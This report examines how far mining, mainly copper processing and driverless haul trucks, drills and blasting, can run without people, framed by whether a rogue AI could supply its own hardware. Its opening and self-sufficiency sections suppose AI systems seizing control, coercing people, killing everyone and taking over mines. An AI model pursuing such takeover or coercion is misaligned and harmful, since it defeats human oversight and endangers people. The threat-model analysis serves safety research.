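# How far mining can be automated and whether AI could obtain raw materials without people

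## What a mine does and what it means for AI to need no people

Mining is the extraction of metals, minerals and fuels from the ground. Computers depend on it, since a data centre contains copper cable, steel, aluminium and silicon chips, and the power stations and lines that supply it contain much more metal. Mining companies have automated some of the work, most famously with driverless trucks, but people still do the planning, servicing and repairs. This reliance on people would matter to a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own goals outside human control. Its hardware would wear out, and to maintain it or build more, the AI would need raw materials, which it would have to obtain itself or get from people willing or forced to supply them.

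Public discussion of automated mining is mostly about trucks, but haulage is only one of many steps in producing metal. Copper illustrates the other steps well, because almost all electrical equipment contains it and turning its ore into metal takes most of the kinds of plant that other metals need.

### From rock to metal

A mine begins with exploration. Geologists drill holes into a promising deposit and measure the metal in the samples, which helps them predict the quality of the surrounding rock. Engineers then estimate how fast and at what cost they could extract the ore, and what it would sell for. According to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), a study that several large mining companies supported, turning a known but undeveloped deposit into a working mine typically takes 15 to 20 years of exploration and development. Part of that time goes to permits, financing and waiting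 for a price that justifies the investment. An AI with no regulators or shareholders might skip much of this part, but it would still have to find the ore and build the mine.

Ore is mostly worthless rock. According to S&P Global, the average ore grade at South American copper mines fell from about 1.3 percent in 2000 to 0.7 percent in recent years. A tonne of ore now holds about 7 kilograms of copper, down from 13, so mines must dig, haul and grind nearly twice as much ore to produce the same amount of metal.

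In an open-pit mine, machines first strip away the soil and the overburden, which is the barren rock above the ore. They then cut steps, or benches, into the walls of the pit to reach deeper ore (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy and Environmental Profile of the U.S. Mining Industry*, 2013). A rig drills a pattern of holes in a bench, and explosives placed in the holes break the rock into boulders. Excavators load the boulders into haul trucks, which carry them to a crusher in or near the pit. Some mines use conveyors or trains for part of the trip.

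Most copper ore contains sulphur compounds and goes next to a concentrator. Crushers there break the rock into pieces of 18 to 20 centimetres and then of 2.5 to 5 centimetres, according to the Copper Development Association's *Processing of Copper Ore*. Rotating mills filled with water and steel balls grind the pieces to fine sand. The next step is froth flotation, which the University of Arizona's *Copper Mining and Processing* describes. Chemicals in the slurry coat the copper minerals and make them repel water, air bubbles lift the coated grains to the surface, and the plant skims off the froth while the waste sinks. The plant then thickens and filters the froth into a concentrate that is about 30 percent copper. Real plants lose some of the copper, but without losses our tonne of ore would yield some 23 kilograms of concentrate and leave 977 kilograms of waste, called tailings, to store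 behind a dam.

A smelter heats the concentrate to about 1,260 °C, separating it into slag, a glassy waste, and matte, a mixture of copper, sulphur and iron that is nearly 60 percent copper. A converter burns off the iron and sulphur to leave blister copper, which is 98 percent pure. Another furnace removes oxygen and casts the metal into slabs that are 99 percent pure. In the last step, electrolysis, the slabs hang in a bath of copper sulphate and acid for two weeks while an electric current moves the copper onto thin sheets, called cathodes, which end up 99.99 percent pure. A finished cathode weighs about 170 kilograms, according to the University of Arizona. At today's South American grades, that much copper comes from 24 tonnes of ore.

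Operators can use a shorter route for ores in which the copper is bound to oxygen. They pile up crushed ore, trickle dilute sulphuric acid through the heap, draw the copper out of the acid with a solvent and recover it by electrolysis. This avoids the grinding mills, the flotation tanks and the smelter. But about 80 percent of mined copper goes through flotation, smelting and refining instead, according to the Copper Development Association.

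These stages are rarely all in one place. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), an annual summary from the US Geological Survey, estimates that Chile mined 5.3 million tons of copper in 2025 and refined 1.7 million, while China mined 1.8 million and refined 14 million. Much of the world's copper therefore crosses an ocean before it becomes usable metal, so an AI that took over a mine in Chile would also need a port and a ship, or a smelter nearby.

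Underground mining replaces the pit with shafts and tunnels. It moves less barren rock, but each tonne of ore costs more to reach, and companies generally accept that cost only for richer ore. The consultancy AME found that the average grade of sulphide ore in 2023 was 0.96 percent in underground mines and 0.52 percent in open pits. Underground mines also use different machines, such as the load-haul-dump unit, a low vehicle that scoops up broken ore and carries it a short distance through the tunnels. It sometimes collects the ore from a stope, the cavity that extraction leaves behind, where the roof can fall on it. Satellite positioning does not work underground, and radio needs its own network. Evidence that trucks can drive themselves around a large open pit therefore applies only partly to tunnels.

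All of this depends on other work that produces no ore. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), from the Western Australian Department of Mines and Petroleum, lists things that planners must fit in and around a driverless fleet, including fuel stations, workshops, roads, electricity supply, bores that pump out groundwater, a wireless network, and the recovery of broken-down machines. The pit must also be surveyed repeatedly, because its shape changes with every blast and driverless machines steer by a digital map of it. The department warns that if nobody updates the survey plans, the machines may drive into areas they should not enter.

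### What "autonomous" means at a mine

Mining engineers distinguish several ways of running a machine that outsiders easily confuse. In manual operation, a person drives from the cab. In remote operation, a person still drives, but from a safe distance or an office in another city, which moves the labour without eliminating it. An autonomous machine does its task without anyone steering it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum calls a machine autonomous if it can accomplish its tasks "within a set of defined operations" without human intervention or direct control. A truck that hauls by itself therefore meets the definition even if a person has to change its tyres.

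The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for the Implementation of Autonomous Systems in Mining* (2019) gives the fullest scale, adapted from the levels that car engineers use for self-driving. The group is a network of mining companies, equipment makers and researchers. At levels 0 and 1, the operator keeps control throughout. A level 2 machine does part of its task alone. A level 3 machine works on its own for sustained periods inside a designated area and stops when it needs help, and somebody must be available to drive it by hand. A level 4 machine handles minor problems itself and stops for riskier ones. Level 5, "fully autonomous", adds only that the machine can work outside a designated area. It still stops when the risk is high, and the definition still includes an operator or supervisor.

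None of these levels describes a mine that nobody ever visits. This report therefore adds a further category, fully unattended operation, in which machines also do everything that the supervisor and the site crews do now.

| Mode | Who controls the machine | Who deals with a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A driver on board | The driver and site crews |
| Remote | A driver elsewhere | Site crews |
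| Supervised autonomous | Software, for a defined task | A supervisor and site crews |
| Fully unattended | Software | Other machines |

In *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), the NSW Resources Regulator in Australia points out that people still enter the zone where machines work with nobody on board. They inspect, maintain and repair the machines, look after the roads and drive service vehicles. The regulator adds that a driver hears, smells and feels that something is going wrong with a machine, but an operator in a control room does not, so a small fault may become serious before anybody notices. Gareth Topham, a functional safety specialist at the mining company Rio Tinto, told International Mining, a trade magazine, that people at mines deal every day with "degraded modes or unexpected situations", even with fully autonomous systems.

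The label for a whole mine is even looser. The Global Mining Guidelines Group calls an operation "highly autonomous" when all or most of its equipment is at level 3 or above. This definition covers only machines, so a mine could qualify while employing several hundred mechanics, electricians and surveyors. However, these documents are some years old, and they define terms and safety duties, so they don't show how often a truck in 2026 needs help.

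### What self-sufficiency would require

The standard used here comes from *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, industry and robots that support them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers what exists in the world as well as what AI can do. Cotra notes that an AI might be capable of running power plants and still fall short because people had never handed the plants over, and the same is true of mines.

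Self-sufficiency is also a high standard, and an AI could be dangerous long before meeting it. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for physical work. But an AI that was not self-sufficient could not survive for long after killing everyone.

In her account, the AIs first maintain, repair and eventually replace their equipment, and then expand. For mining, it helps to separate repair from replacement because they use different materials.

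Keeping existing hardware running takes electricity, spare parts and labour, but it may take no new metal for years if stockpiles are full. A grid that burns coal needs freshly mined coal all the time, whereas solar panels and dams need no fuel.

Replacing worn-out equipment takes metal, but the metal need not be newly mined. S&P Global puts the world's copper supply in 2025 at 23 million tons from mines and 4 million tons from discarded products. In the United States scrap provides about 30 percent of the supply, but most of this is offcuts from factories, and only 160,000 of some 920,000 tons came from old products, according to Flanagan. These shares reflect what is profitable while people are still using their wiring. Without people, that wiring could be recycled too. Flanagan's summary puts the copper mined in all of history up to 2015 at about 600 million tons, equal to 26 years of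 present mine output. Some of that is scattered or buried in landfills, and robots would have to extract, carry and melt it. Even so, an AI population of constant size could probably meet its copper needs from scrap for a long time. Copper is a favourable case, however, and scrap copper cannot replace other materials that chip factories need, such as high-purity quartz.

Growth makes mining unavoidable. Cotra expects that the first extra copies might come from more efficient software on the same chips, which needs no more metal. Once those savings run out, further copies need more chips, buildings and power plants, and she names quartz from specialised mines among the inputs. Scrap only delays the need for mining. If an AI industry began by using one million tons of copper a year and doubled its use every two years, it would go through 600 million tons in less than 17 years.

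### Why 95 percent automated is not 95 percent independent

Suppose a mine needs 1,000 hours of human work a day, and machines take over 950 of them. People spend the remaining 50 hours repairing trucks, freeing the crusher when a boulder jams it, keeping the pumps going and updating the survey. The company benefits greatly, since each hour of labour now yields twenty times as much ore. But if the people leave, the first boulder that jams the crusher stops the flow of ore. Production falls to zero once the stockpile beyond the crusher is gone, even though machines had taken over 95 percent of the human work.

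The arithmetic differs because the tasks cannot stand in for one another. Where every task is essential, output is limited by the task that is furthest behind:

output = capacity × the smallest fraction of any essential task that gets done

If machines do all the work in 95 percent of the hours but one essential task is not done at all, the smallest fraction is zero. The formula does not use the share of hours automated.

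How long the mine could run without people depends on how often the machines need help. Suppose a fleet has 50 driverless trucks, and each one stops at random, once every ten days on average, with a problem it cannot resolve. With nobody to restart them, about 18 would still be running after ten days and two or three after thirty. These figures are optimistic, because one stalled truck can block a road for all the others. If each truck stopped this way only once every ten years on average, the fleet would run for a long time unattended. Yet in both cases the software would do very close to 100 percent of the driving.

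The last 5 percent is not always decisive, because some of the work at a mine exists only because people are there. The Department of Mines and Petroleum devotes much of its code to barriers, access rules, separate roads for staff vehicles and emergency drills, and a mine without people could drop most of these. Trucks that now stop in uncertain situations could keep going, at the risk of an occasional collision. The remaining tasks matter only if they are essential, which has to be established task by task.

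In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that if a robot does 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the last 1 percent. Cotra would rather track how many people the AIs could not do without, since they might coerce or win over a few thousand people but could not do so with millions.

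Whether AI could obtain its raw materials without people therefore depends on three unknowns: what work remains at mines and plants after automation, whether robots can do that work, and how much mining an AI would need. The second depends partly on the third. A robot that takes ten times as long as a mechanic to change a pump is useless to a company with a production target, but it might be good enough for an AI that needed only a few truckloads of ore a day. To double its hardware every year, an AI would need a great many robots that work at about the pace of a human crew.

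## Operating records of driverless haul trucks

Driverless haul trucks have worked commercially since 2008, and their record shows how quickly mines adopt automation and what work people still have to do afterwards. Evans explains in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that haulage suited automation because trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled environment, whereas drilling, blasting and maintenance are less predictable.

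### How autonomous haulage works

The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu sells a driverless haulage system called FrontRunner. According to Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system*, each truck steers by a stored map of the haul roads and the areas for loading, dumping, refuelling and maintenance. The truck finds its place on the map by precise satellite positioning. A wireless network links it to the mine's central computer, which assigns it a route and a load. Komatsu uses one program to guide the machines and another to manage the fleet, according to Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work*.

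On a typical trip, the truck first drives to a shovel or loader, which a person usually operates (Komatsu, *What is a FrontRunner AHS truck, and how do they operate?*). A touch screen in the shovel shows the position, direction and speed of every nearby vehicle, and the operator uses it to call the truck into place. Once loaded, the truck takes ore to the crusher or waste rock to a dump, tips out the load and returns.

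The system keeps vehicles apart by reserving a stretch of road ahead of each truck, called its permission line (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, mostly at the University of Queensland, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, 2024). Vehicles with human drivers broadcast their positions, and the system draws a safety zone around each of them. If a zone overlaps a truck's permission line, the truck brakes. The drivers can see the permission lines on a screen in their cabs, so they can keep out of the way.

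The map cannot include a fallen boulder or a vehicle whose transmitter has failed, so the trucks also carry radar and laser sensors. The laser unit on trucks from Caterpillar, Komatsu's American rival, spins 600 times a minute and fires its 64 lasers more than a million times a second to locate solid objects in the truck's path.

A truck stops when something blocks its way, when it strays from its lane or when it loses its wireless connection. Some stops end by themselves, for instance when a vehicle blocking the way drives off. In other cases a worker has to go out to the truck, suspend its autonomous mode so that it cannot set off unexpectedly, climb into the cab and drive it away.

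People supervise the trucks from a control room. One controller, in an interview quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, described looking after an average of 25 trucks with the help of one "builder". CiDi, a Chinese supplier of driverless systems, reports about one supervisor per 100 trucks at some sites, according to Charles Pitts of the mining magazine Skillings. Pitts cautions that the ratio depends on the mine's layout, the traffic and the number of exceptions that need a person. Because controllers work entirely through screens and radios, software could probably take over their job more easily than that of the worker who climbs into a stalled truck. But controllers cannot see the state of the roads, so they rely on people in the pit to warn them when a ramp has become slippery.

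### Eighteen years of deployment

Komatsu began testing driverless trucks in 1990 and deployed its first commercial system in 2008. Caterpillar followed in 2012 with its first commercial-scale deployment, at iron ore mines owned by the Australian company Fortescue (Caterpillar, 2026). Growth was slow for a decade. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a worldwide total of 1,070 trucks in 2022, up 39 percent from the year before, with 706 of them in Australia.

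Most of the well-known Australian fleets haul iron ore in the Pilbara, a dry and thinly populated region in the north-west. Rio Tinto's fleet there is more than 90 percent autonomous, according to Evans, and all 41 trucks at BHP's South Flank mine run without drivers. These are new or very large operations with a single brand of truck, which makes them easier to automate.

Roy Hill, another Pilbara iron ore mine, was a harder case because it had trucks from both Caterpillar and Hitachi and wanted to keep them. The Swedish equipment maker Epiroc fitted them with its own control system, which works with any brand. Driverless operation began in July 2021, according to Epiroc. Epiroc (2023) announced a plan to convert 96 trucks, and KHL's *Epiroc wins order for world’s largest single autonomous mine* gave 2024 as the expected end of the project. In October 2025, Epiroc (2025) announced the conversion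 of all 78 trucks, but only 60 were operating autonomously, and it expected to deploy the rest by December. Roy Hill thus needed more than four years to change over its existing fleet, even though it had the money, the supplier and a control centre in Perth, 1,100 kilometres away.

The trucks at Roy Hill are heavily used. By January 2026 they had moved more than 300 million tonnes in 1.2 million trips, according to Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026), or about 250 tonnes a trip. In November, The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) put the total above 500 million. At 250 tonnes a trip, that increase works out to about 33 loads a day per truck if all 78 ran throughout those ten months.

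Since 2024, most of the growth has been in China. The data company GlobalData, cited in the trade publication Mining Technology, counted 2,080 autonomous haul trucks in operation worldwide in July 2024 and 3,832 in July 2025, an increase of 84 percent. The number in China rose from 562 to 2,090, while the number in Australia rose from 927 to 1,024. Outside China, the total grew by 15 percent.

The Chinese fleets mostly haul coal. In July 2025, the state-owned CHN Energy had the largest fleet, with 509 trucks, and Guanghui Energy's Baishihu mine had the largest at a single site, with 420. The state-owned power company Huaneng deployed 100 battery-electric trucks in 2025 at the Yimin mine in Inner Mongolia, where they face temperatures of minus 48.5 °C, according to Mining Technology. Huaneng plans to expand that fleet to between 300 and 500 trucks, according to China Daily. The technology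 has also spread to smaller operations. *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a limestone quarry with eight trucks.

In April 2026, Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck, which can carry 290 tonnes, at a gold mine in Nevada, according to Mining Connection's *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck* (2026). Six months earlier, Komatsu's *Loading and haulage solutions* had put the total at more than 900. Growth for the largest trucks therefore looks steady and much slower than in China.

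### Why the counts disagree

Several newer figures are larger than GlobalData's, and they do not fit together well.

| Source of the count | Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalData | July 2025 | 3,832 | Trucks in operation worldwide |
| GlobalData | July 2025 | 2,090 | Trucks in operation in China |
| China National Coal Association | 2025 | Over 4,000 | Vehicles in China's open-pit coal mines |
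| CNMRA | Probably 2025 | About 4,100 | Trucks delivered to China's open-pit mines, including test vehicles |
| Komatsu | April 2026 | 1,000 | Very large trucks commissioned |
| CiDi | June 2026 | Over 1,900 | Trucks shipped to date |
| EACON | August 2026 | Over 3,000 | Trucks delivered to date |

A coal association official quoted by Chen and colleagues put the Chinese fleet at 88 vehicles in 2020 and more than 4,000 five years later. The later figure is almost twice GlobalData's for China, even though it leaves out metal mines and quarries. Trucks that arrived in the second half of 2025 could explain some of the gap, but not all of it, because CNMRA, a website covering China's mobile robot industry, counts fewer than 1,400 additions in a year.

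A bigger reason is that each organisation counts trucks at a different stage. A mine signs a contract, the supplier ships the truck, the mine tests it with a safety driver on board, and only then does it haul by itself every day. When it later breaks down or wears out, it remains in the supplier's running total. CNMRA includes test vehicles, and a note beside its figure of 3,200 deliveries to Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia seems to mean that not all of these trucks are in operation. In August, Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* that CiDi had reported more than 1,900 shipments. A few weeks earlier, Nordqvist (2026) had put CiDi's fleet at more than 1,700 in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do*.

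Contracts are the weakest evidence. The Chinese manufacturer Tonly has agreed to supply 800 driverless electric trucks to a customer in Xinjiang, but according to Skillings, this is a delivery target and none of the trucks has been confirmed as working. The wait for delivery can also be long. Fortescue ordered 360 battery-electric driverless trucks for delivery between 2025 and 2030, and Mishra (2026), in *Fortescue deploys first battery-electric haul truck at Eliwana mine*, reported the arrival of the company's first battery-electric haul truck only in December 2026.

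Truck size also complicates the comparison. Tonly's trucks for Xinjiang belong to the 90-tonne class, so the 290-tonne Komatsu in Nevada carries about as much as three of them. Utilisation differs too. At the Heidaigou coal mine in China, 17 driverless trucks made 163,000 trips in the two years after the safety drivers left the cabs in May 2023, according to China Daily's *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (2025). That is about 14 trips per truck per day, less than half the rate at Roy Hill, although the fleet may have started smaller, which would make the rate higher. Tonnes moved without a driver would be a better measure of automation than the number of trucks, but few mines outside the largest fleets publish that figure.

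### How soon driverless trucks could replace the rest

About 28,000 large mining trucks are at work worldwide, according to ABB's *Accelerating the electrification of heavy vehicles* (2026), which cites an industry body, the International Council on Mining and Metals. GlobalData's 3,832 driverless trucks would be 14 percent of that total. But ABB gives no minimum size for a "large" truck, and if the 28,000 exclude the lighter models common in Chinese coal mines, the true share is lower. Excluding China's driverless trucks from GlobalData's count would reduce the share to 6 percent.

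It is tempting to extend the recent growth until it covers the whole fleet. The answer depends almost entirely on which growth rate one picks. The number of years needed is

years = ln(28,000 / 3,832) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

and the published figures support at least four rates.

| Yearly growth | Origin of the rate | Years from July 2025 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | World, July 2024 to July 2025 | 3.3 | Late 2028 |
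| 39% | World, 2022 | 6.0 | Mid-2031 |
| 15% | Outside China, July 2024 to July 2025 | 14 | About 2040 |
| 5% | GlobalData's forecast for 2030 | 41 | About 2066 |

The last row reflects GlobalData's forecast that the world total would reach only about 5,000 by the end of 2030, which already looks too low. By the summer of 2026, Komatsu, CiDi and EACON had together commissioned or delivered about 5,900 trucks, and that sum excludes Caterpillar's. The three companies' figures count different things, so the sum is not a fleet total, but the world total could still be below 5,000 only if more than 900 of these trucks were idle, in testing or scrapped.

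Other forecasts have also been too low or too high. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast that the world total would pass 1,800 by the end of 2025, but GlobalData counted twice that number five months before that date. The China National Coal Association expected more than 5,000 trucks in China by the end of 2025 and 10,000 in 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *China launches 100 AI-powered mining trucks in global first for automation*. The association's later figure for 2025 was just over 4,000.

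A constant growth rate is a poor model for the later stages of automation. The first mines to automate had long lives, big fleets and good roads. Many of the remaining trucks work at small or old mines, where the cost of a wireless network and a control room is harder to recover. Kits that convert existing trucks could help here. EACON, which sells such kits, fitted them to six Komatsu trucks at the Havana gold pit in Western Australia. The trucks ran without safety drivers first by day and later also at night. All of these rates also describe companies that automate when it is profitable. An AI that had taken over a mine would have different reasons to automate, but it would still need the sensors, the network and people or machines to install them.

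### Measured effects on output and safety

The evidence on output comes largely from companies that sell the systems or have bought them. A project official at Yimin predicted at the launch that the new trucks could raise transport efficiency by up to 20 percent over manned ones. The Brazilian company Vale runs 19 driverless trucks at its Salobo copper mine and is aiming for a 7 percent increase in the total amount of rock moved, according to Pitts. A CiDi fleet of 56 driverless trucks, which shares a mine's main roads with about 500 manned vehicles, has only matched the efficiency of human drivers, according to CNMRA. That result may be a better guide to performance in heavy mixed traffic than the Yimin prediction.

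For a mining company, the difference between matching a driver and beating one by 20 percent can decide whether automation is worth its cost. How often a truck needs a person is far more important to whether machines could do the hauling alone, but the published records hardly cover it. Epiroc's October 2025 announcement gives tonnes and kilometres for Roy Hill but not the number of stops that required a worker. Pitts lists the frequency of remote intervention among the things operators ought to measure.

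The safety evidence is stronger. At Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine, the rate of incidents involving haul trucks fell by more than 90 percent over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report this figure, which Pascoe, McGough and Jansz calculated from the mine's own records. It compares a single site before and after the introduction, so other changes at the mine may have contributed. Rio Tinto has also reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at its manual ones, though this is the company's own figure.

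Some safety claims are narrower than they sound. Komatsu's website lists "0 systems-related injuries" over 17 years of operation, which excludes any injury that investigators blame on something other than the system. China Daily, citing the mine's deputy director, reports that trucks at Heidaigou drove 710,000 kilometres without an accident, but the trucks at Roy Hill cover that distance within weeks.

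A stopped truck counts as a success in safety records, but in a mine without people, any truck that needed a worker after stopping would stay out of service.

### What goes wrong, and what would still go wrong without people

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 official summaries of incidents with driverless haul trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. The state regulator publishes these summaries so that other mines can learn from them. They are useful for showing how the system fails, but they cannot be used to calculate an accident rate because they do not include the hours the trucks worked. Ordinary breakdowns would not appear in them either.

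In the most common kind of incident, with 18 cases, a manned vehicle entered a driverless truck's reserved path. The vehicles collided in seven of these cases. One collision, in August 2014, involved a water cart, a tanker that sprays the roads to keep down dust. The mine had opened a new turning loop in the control system without marking it on the ground. A driverless truck turned into the loop at about 40 kilometres an hour, detected the water cart and could not stop in time. PACE Today reported that the driver of the cart had minor injuries. In other cases, drivers misread the screen showing the trucks' routes or were looking at it instead of the road.

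Recovering stalled trucks has also led to incidents. In October 2018, a worker restarted a truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck had not yet begun broadcasting its position. In December 2019, two trucks lost their connection and two workers went out to move them. When the workers switched off their own vehicles, the safety zones around those vehicles disappeared. Although every component worked as designed, the trucks then resumed driving while one worker was entering a cab and the other was about to climb aboard.

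Most of these incidents would disappear if people left the mine and machines took over the other vehicles, because a single system could then plan every route. Stalled trucks would still need to be recovered, and some new designs would make that harder. EACON says it has adapted its software to a truck that has no cab and can drive in both directions. A worker or a humanoid robot could not climb in and drive such a truck away, so recovery would depend on remote control or a tow.

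The incidents that did not involve people were fewer but are more worrying for an unattended mine. In ten of the 53 cases, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. One turned sideways and rolled over, and in two cases a truck ran into another driverless truck. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that emergency braking, which the software starts when a truck leaves its lane, may be the wrong response to a skid. Better software could correct that. Some roads were wet because water carts had sprayed too much, which is also avoidable, but others were wet from rain.

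Communication failures would also persist. In February 2019 a driverless truck stopped when the wireless network failed. When the signal came back, its sensors detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed into the parked truck. The head of the company said the autonomous system had not failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think some kind of communication error occurred. In another case lightning struck a truck, burst a tyre and damaged the cab and the cabinet that holds the autonomous controls. Software updates are also a risk, and mines put considerable effort into testing them before installation.

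The two largest groups, incidents with manned vehicles and skids, account for 28 of the 53 incidents. The researchers do not sort all the others into numbered categories, so we cannot calculate the exact share of each kind of failure. Among those 28, incidents with manned vehicles outnumber skids by almost two to one. Removing people would thus make the traffic safer but leave a smaller number of failures that disable a truck until somebody repairs it.

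### The vehicles around the trucks

The trucks depend on excavators to load them, bulldozers to push rock into place and tidy the dumps, graders to smooth the roads, and water carts. At most driverless mines, people still operate much of this equipment. In October 2025, Epiroc was finishing changes to how Roy Hill's support vehicles communicate with the trucks, but these changes did not make the support vehicles driverless.

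Water carts are the easiest to automate because they are essentially haul trucks with tanks and follow the same roads. Komatsu had added driverless water carts to its system by April 2026, but did not publish how many were in service. Driverless carts that share the haul trucks' traffic plan could prevent accidents like the one in 2014. They might still overwater the roads, because avoiding that depends on judging the road's condition.

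Bulldozers have reached a stage between remote and autonomous operation. At the Lake Vermont coal mine in Australia, one person at a remote workstation supervises up to four of them, and the machines are in use 25 percent more of the time than before, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. In the kind of system they describe, the operator assigns a bulldozer to a strip of ground and makes the first push by remote control. The machine then repeats the push by itself, but the operator has to reconnect with it after 12 passes. This works for moving large volumes of loose rock in straight lines, but clearing spilled boulders from a haul road is a different task each time. Even the repetitive work requires a manned excavator to clean up the area where the bulldozers turn back. In 2019 one of the bulldozers collided with an excavator doing this.

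Excavators are mostly still manned, though at Heidaigou an operator in an office loads the driverless trucks with a 700-tonne shovel by joystick.

Automation appears to have progressed least for graders. The Western Australian summaries include them among the manually driven vehicles that crossed the trucks' paths, and Komatsu mentions water trucks but not graders in its 2026 account of automation beyond haulage. The trucks could run for a while without anyone grading the roads, but heavy traffic cuts ruts and scatters rock, which slow the trucks and damage their tyres, and people still have to change the tyres.

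## Operating records of drilling, blasting, loading and underground mining

Rock must be drilled, blasted and loaded before a driverless truck can carry it, and companies have automated these tasks very unevenly. Some drill rigs work through a shift with little help, but people still place most explosives and control most loaders as they fill their buckets, though a growing number do so from a control room.

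### Drilling blast holes

At Yandi, one of BHP's iron ore mines in the Pilbara, the rigs drill blast holes largely by themselves, according to Mining Monthly. A rig drives to the next hole, levels itself and drills to the planned depth, at most about 14 metres. Its sensors measure torque, rotation speed and downward pressure, which give some indication of the rock type and can reveal a cavity. If the rig gets into difficulty, an operator takes over by remote control. MQ World describes another fleet that also handles the drill pipes and finishes the hole automatically.

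By June 2022 BHP had 26 such rigs at five mines, all run from Perth. BHP (2022) announced that they had drilled more than 25 million metres, which is about 1.8 million holes at 14 metres each. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 426 autonomous drills worldwide in June 2026, with 166 in Australia, 58 in Chile, 43 in Brazil and 38 in Canada. This count includes rigs that have the technology installed but may not be using it. China has more than half of the driverless trucks GlobalData counted but is not among the top four countries for drills.

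A mine needs far fewer drills than trucks, so that total covers more mines than a comparison with the 3,832 driverless trucks suggests. At BHP's average of about five drills per mine, 426 rigs would equip about 80 mines.

One person usually supervises up to three rigs. Yandi had this ratio, and the contractor Thiess uses it too, with an operator who tells the rigs when to start on the next row, according to Caterpillar. Sandvik's *AutoMine® Autonomous*, which describes a competing system, also gives a range of one to three. A truck controller may look after 25 machines, but few mines have enough drills to give one person that many, so the lower ratio doesn't show that drills need eight times as much help.

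The main gain for the mining company is time. A manager at Atlas Copco, which supplied the Yandi rigs, said that on their best days the rigs drilled for 11.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, compared with about 8.5 hours when people drove them. This compares the machines' best days with people's ordinary ones, but the rigs do save time because they don't stop for lunch and nobody has to travel out to them at shift change. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a 37 percent increase in the drilling rate at another mine, KGHM's Robinson.

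Drill bits wear out, and workers have traditionally changed them manually. Epiroc's *Automatic Bit Changer for Pit Viper drills DTH* describes a device that can unscrew the old bit, take a new one from a carousel and fit it without help. Epiroc sells it for several models, including as an addition to existing rigs, but publishes no figure for how many are in use. Somebody still has to restock the carousel, and the rigs also stop for fuel, water and maintenance.

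The rigs can move between drilling areas as well as between holes, though not always safely. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found six incidents involving autonomous drills in the Western Australian records. In one, a rig on its way to a new area hit a parked vehicle. In another, somebody had entered the wrong boundary in the control system, and a rig drove into an area where a manned drill was working. Workers saw it and had the control room stop it about 15 metres away. In a mine without people, nobody could be hit, but a wrong boundary could still send a rig into another machine or over the edge of a bench.

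### Charging the holes

Before a blast, a crew measures the depth of each hole and checks it for water. The crew lowers a primer, which is a detonator with a small booster charge, into the hole and then adds the bulk explosive, often ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil. They put gravel, called stemming, on top to keep the force of the explosion in the rock. In a conventional blast, the crew then connects the holes with wires or tubes, clears the area and fires.

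Automation of blast-hole charging has only reached trials and a handful of commercial machines. Orica, one of the largest suppliers of mining explosives, was still planning customer trials in August 2026, according to its *Surface Mining Automation Program advances support for safer, more efficient drill and blast operations* (2026). Its first two products are a machine that measures the holes by itself and an explosives truck that a person operates remotely. Orica plans to add modules for placing primers and stemming later.

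Jevons Robotics, a start-up that two former Orica executives founded in Perth in 2022, is further ahead on some steps. Its electric vehicle carries up to six tonnes and finds the holes with cameras. InvestMETS's *Orica likes the look of Jevons ARTEV1000 robot* reports that it has loaded explosives for production blasts by remote control, with nobody on the bench, and has placed stemming autonomously. According to International Mining, the machine was placing stemming in a trial at Fortescue's Eliwana mine in December 2024 and was due to load explosives there later. Newmont has since agreed to use a smaller model to charge holes beside high rock walls. Mining Monthly's *Newmont deploying Jevons' explosives robot* calls this only the second commercial deployment of the company's platform. One of the founders hopes for up to 80 units in five years, which would still be few for an industry with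 thousands of mines.

Other products eliminate a step instead of automating it. Orica's *WebGen wireless blasting technology surpasses 500,000 primers fired globally* (2026) describes a primer that a radio signal sets off through the rock, so the crew has no wires to connect. This would suit an unattended mine well, because tying wires across rough ground is awkward for a robot. But each blast destroys its primers, so the mine would depend on a factory to make more and on a supply of explosives.

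### Why excavators lag behind trucks

A haul truck follows a road, whereas an excavator digs into a heap of broken rock that is different every time. The bucket may hit fine material, a boulder or rock that the blast barely loosened. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) reviews earlier attempts to automate digging. The simplest controllers move the bucket along a fixed path. Others limit the digging force so that the machine does not stall, but they leave the bucket partly empty when the ground is harder than expected. One model was trained on experiments with a single soil type, and it was unclear whether it could handle others.

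Learning by trial and error in simulation has given better results. In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025), a 12-ton excavator removed boulders 0.4 to 0.7 metres across in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 83 percent for human operators. It learned to drag rocks along hard ground and dig directly into soft ground. Most failures occurred when a small rock disappeared from the sensors' view as the bucket approached.

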